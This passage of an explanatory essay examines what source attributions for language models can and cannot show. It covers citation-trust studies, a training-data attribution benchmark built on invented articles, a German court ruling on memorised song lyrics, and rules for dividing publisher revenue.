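This is a good argument for sharing methods, but shared mathematics doesn't imply a shared question. Suppose a program multiplies its input by the average of its training numbers and then adds 1. Its training numbers were 1, 2 and 6, so for an input of 2 it outputs 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. We can now delete one thing at a time and subtract the new output from 7:

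- If we set the input to 0, the output is 1, a difference of 6.
- If we retrain without the 6, the output is 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4, a difference of 3.
- If we disable the step that adds 1, the output is 6, a difference of 1.

The differences are all calculated the same way, but they give separate information about the user's input, the program's training and its internal steps. We can't tell from a difference of 3 for the training number that the program multiplies, or from a difference of 1 for the last step what the program learned from.

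Zhang and colleagues don't really deny this. They call the three kinds of information complementary and say that studying only one is not enough to understand a model. In their example, scores for the input might suggest that a model ignores sensitive characteristics, while examining its components reveals neurons that encode biased patterns.

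## What users, auditors and rights holders can conclude from a source

A source trace can be all someone needs to answer a question, even when it doesn't explain how the model produced its output. People usually want one of three things from a trace, and they can make a different mistake with each.

| Who | Question | What answers it | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Is this claim true? | A reliable page that supports it | Concluding that the model took the claim from that page |
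| An auditor | Which data caused this behaviour, and how can we fix it? | A list of likely documents, then a retraining test | Concluding that deleting the top document would fix it |
| A rights holder | Did the model copy my work, and what am I owed? | A long, distinctive match for copying, and an agreed measure of influence for payment | Treating one method's score as the work's true contribution |

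### Checking a claim

A user who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a trustworthy page that says so. A post-rationalised citation to such a page is as useful as a faithful one, because the page is equally good evidence whether or not the model used it. But the user has to open the page to check that it supports the claim and is a suitable source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations it examined distorted their sources and that 27.1% led to sources unsuitable for the subject.

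Chatbot users rarely check references. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People describe themselves as more careful. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, though not always. These results can both be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time.

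Citations raise trust even in people who don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Some participants got valid citations, and others got random links from other people's questions. The researchers found the valid links by searching Google for the finished answer, so even these pages had not been in the model's input.

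Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but that five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did.

Participants had to move the mouse over a link's number to see its address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and they trusted those answers less. Because they chose which answers to check, they may have picked ones they already doubted, as the theory behind the experiment predicts, so this result doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Answers with random citations that participants checked got an average rating of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra trust in answers with citations may therefore come mostly from people who don't check them, although this comparison involves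 few answers and participants again chose which ones to check.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans, using answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics. Randomly chosen participants saw the answers with reference links, and others saw the same text without them. The links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and their quality hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced one of an answer's links with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02 points. Any other links in the answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every source were fake.

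One of Google's original answers gave Li and Aral a better test of faulty links than the one they had planned. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, the AI Overview included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article whose title showed that it was about fighting deflation. Li and Aral left this answer out of their comparison of good and bad links because its reference was already faulty, but its topic was one of only three on which adding links significantly increased trust.

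Studies disagree about whether people prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), users did, and irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with preference as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), researchers who judged 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources. In a second, much smaller dataset, judges penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Expertise may explain why the researchers and the *Search Arena* users differed, although the two groups also judged different kinds of answers.

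Both trust experiments took place in spring 2024, and participants never found out whether the answers were right. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, sometimes with source icons or a confidence rating. The icons and ratings slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Sources therefore matter most when users can't judge the answer any other way, which is also when an unchecked citation can do the most harm.

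When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, they also recorded the mistake described in the table's first row. One participant said a link makes it seem that "they actually went in and did research to formulate this answer". In a generate-then-retrieve system, that impression is false even when the linked page supports every word of the answer. Participants liked designs that showed an excerpt from the source, which makes it easier to check whether the source supports the answer.

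### Finding something to fix

Developers are the people who most want to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars, then surveyed 31 model developers. Developers wanted reliable results and tools flexible enough to follow up their own hunches while debugging. They generally preferred scores for groups of training examples to scores for single examples.

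Most research has instead studied how removing one example affects one prediction. The developers' preference makes sense, because the effect of one document is often smaller than the random variation between training runs, and a faulty document often has near-duplicates. However, the samples were small, and the researchers recruited interviewees from their own network.

An auditor usually starts with an answer and a huge collection of documents, and needs a list short enough to read. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a benchmark called FakeWiki to test methods that produce such lists. It consists of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, so a model can't have learned about them elsewhere. The test works as follows:

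1. Language models write the articles and five short questions about each one.
2. They also write paraphrases, new texts built around the facts that answer the questions, and "anti-documents". An anti-document keeps an article's topic and much of its wording but removes or changes the facts needed for the answers.
3. The researchers train nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and their variants, but not on the questions.
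4. They ask each model the questions, either plainly or in one of four disguises.
5. For each answer, a method ranks the documents. It succeeds if the original article or a variant that keeps the facts is in the top ten.

The anti-documents are a clever addition because they don't support the answer, yet a method that only matches topics will rank them as highly as the real source.

The researchers compared eleven ordinary text searches with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison between the answer and the internal values each document produces in the model. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers with known sources, using anti-documents as examples of what to reject. The table gives success rates averaged over the nine models. The text-search column shows the best of the eleven searches for each model and type of question.

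| How the researchers asked | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel is a clear improvement, but for more than four in five indirect questions, its top ten results included no correct document. It also learned from thousands of answers whose sources the researchers knew, and an auditor of a commercial model would rarely have such data. The researchers tested it on different articles, but these were of the same artificial kind. SteerFuse needs no labelled answers. However, the text search accounts for about 96% of what it gains by combining text search with the model's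 internal values, so its use of those values doesn't show that it traces the model's computation.

### Why deleting the top document may change nothing

Suppose one FakeWiki article gives the height of an invented lighthouse as 41 metres. The model has trained on this article, a paraphrase of it and a third text that gives the same height. It answers "41 metres", and ScoringModel ranks the article first, which the benchmark counts as a success. But if an auditor deletes the article and retrains the model, it can still learn the height from the other two texts. Li and colleagues did not run such a test, and they warn that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

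In this example we can still be confident that the three texts together caused the answer, because the lighthouse appears nowhere else and a model is unlikely to guess its height. This confidence comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, and the ranking adds nothing to it. For an answer about a real lighthouse, the auditor would have only the ranking, and the model might have learned the height from a page outside the searched collection or from a table that the ranking missed.

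A ranking of training documents is a good start to an audit. The auditor can read the top documents, search for other versions of any that look suspicious, remove or correct the whole group, and retrain. Comparing the result with that of removing a random group of the same size would show whether the choice of documents mattered. For a large model, the auditor may only be able to repeat the last stage of training, which limits the test to data used in that stage.

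### Checks that need no explanation

Some audits don't need to show that a source caused the model's output. If a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated, and a high score is no longer good evidence of ability. The evaluator should replace those questions even if the model would have answered them correctly without having seen them. A shared n-gram is enough reason to suspect contamination, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

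Whether a developer had permission to train on a book depends on what the developer copied and on what terms. A complete record of the training data shows what the developer copied. Influence scores can't replace this record, because a copied book can have no measurable effect on the model and score near zero.

Searching for sources after the model has answered is also a poor substitute for good records. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, points out that such a search may fail for proprietary material, which a model can have learned from even though no public page contains it. Owners of private archives are therefore among those who would benefit most from good records.

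### Copying

When a rights holder claims that a model has copied a work, a long match between the model's output and the work can be very strong evidence. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided such a case against OpenAI, brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts and that users were responsible for the outputs they requested.

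The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It compared the outputs with lyrics in the training data and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It therefore held that the model itself contained copies in the legal sense, even though they exist only as numerical weights. It also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover this kind of memorisation. This was a first-instance ruling under German law, and courts elsewhere may treat memorisation differently.

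The reasoning about coincidence is sound, and it didn't require anyone to identify the web page from which the model had learned a song. Popular lyrics appear on many sites, which would make it hard for an auditor to find a single cause. That hardly matters to the owner of the lyrics, whose rights extend to every copy. The court needed to know only that the model could reproduce the words, not how it retrieves them, though a mechanistic explanation could reveal more about the retrieval.

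A match doesn't show what a work contributed to the rest of the model's behaviour. The model might recite a song perfectly but not use it in any other answer, while a textbook might improve thousands of answers without the model ever reproducing a sentence from it. A claim for a share of the revenue therefore needs a separate measurement of the work's contribution.

### Dividing the money

ProRata's answer engine, Gist, draws on articles from participating publishers. The company has offered to share half the revenue with them, based on its estimate of how much their content contributed to each answer. This is much more manageable than tracing the model's training data, but it still requires a definition of "contributed".

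Suppose an answer earns publishers 12 cents, and articles A and B each contain everything needed to write it. Three reasonable rules give three results:

- If each article earns the value lost by removing it alone, neither publisher gets anything, because the other article is enough.
- If the publishers divide the money by Shapley value, each gets 6 cents.
- If the money goes to the article whose wording is closest to the answer, one publisher may get all 12.

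None of these rules measures a true contribution that the others miss. Publishers could reasonably agree to use Shapley values, but copying would distort the payments. If someone adds ten copies of article A to the collection, there are twelve interchangeable articles and each earns 1 cent. The copier collects 10 cents for contributing nothing new, and the publishers of A and B get 1 cent each. Such a scheme would have to detect duplicates and use ordinary provenance records to decide who published first.

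### Choosing the method that suits the claim

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that the choice of method matters even more with training data. They compared twelve methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal values, embeddings from other models, and shared words. They applied these to seven language models with up to 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on five datasets.

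One test checks whether one method's scores predict which of two training documents another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings, both of which compare texts without using the model under investigation. The full rankings from gradients and embeddings had a negligible correlation.

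Even these accuracies may make the methods look more alike than they are. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would score about 100%. This may be why simple gradient similarity predicted the results of influence functions well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average. Someone selecting data can easily correct a consistent reversal, but in a dispute over payment it would rank the most helpful document as the most harmful.

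Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could use their results to pick a method that supports a desired claim, even after other methods had failed to support it. A publisher whose articles share many distinctive words with a model's answers would have reason to propose a keyword method. The developer could reply with a gradient method that ranks the same articles near the bottom. Both could report their scores honestly, but a court that saw only one set could not tell how much the scores depended on the choice of method.

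The study compares the methods with one another, not with the results of retraining, so it can't show which is right. Agreement between two methods wouldn't prove them accurate either, since methods from one family can share the same errors. Naming the method in a contract before anyone has seen the scores would at least stop either side from choosing whichever method favours it. The parties could also test the chosen method on a smaller model that they can afford to retrain, to see whether removing the highest-scoring works changes the model's answers more than removing other works does.
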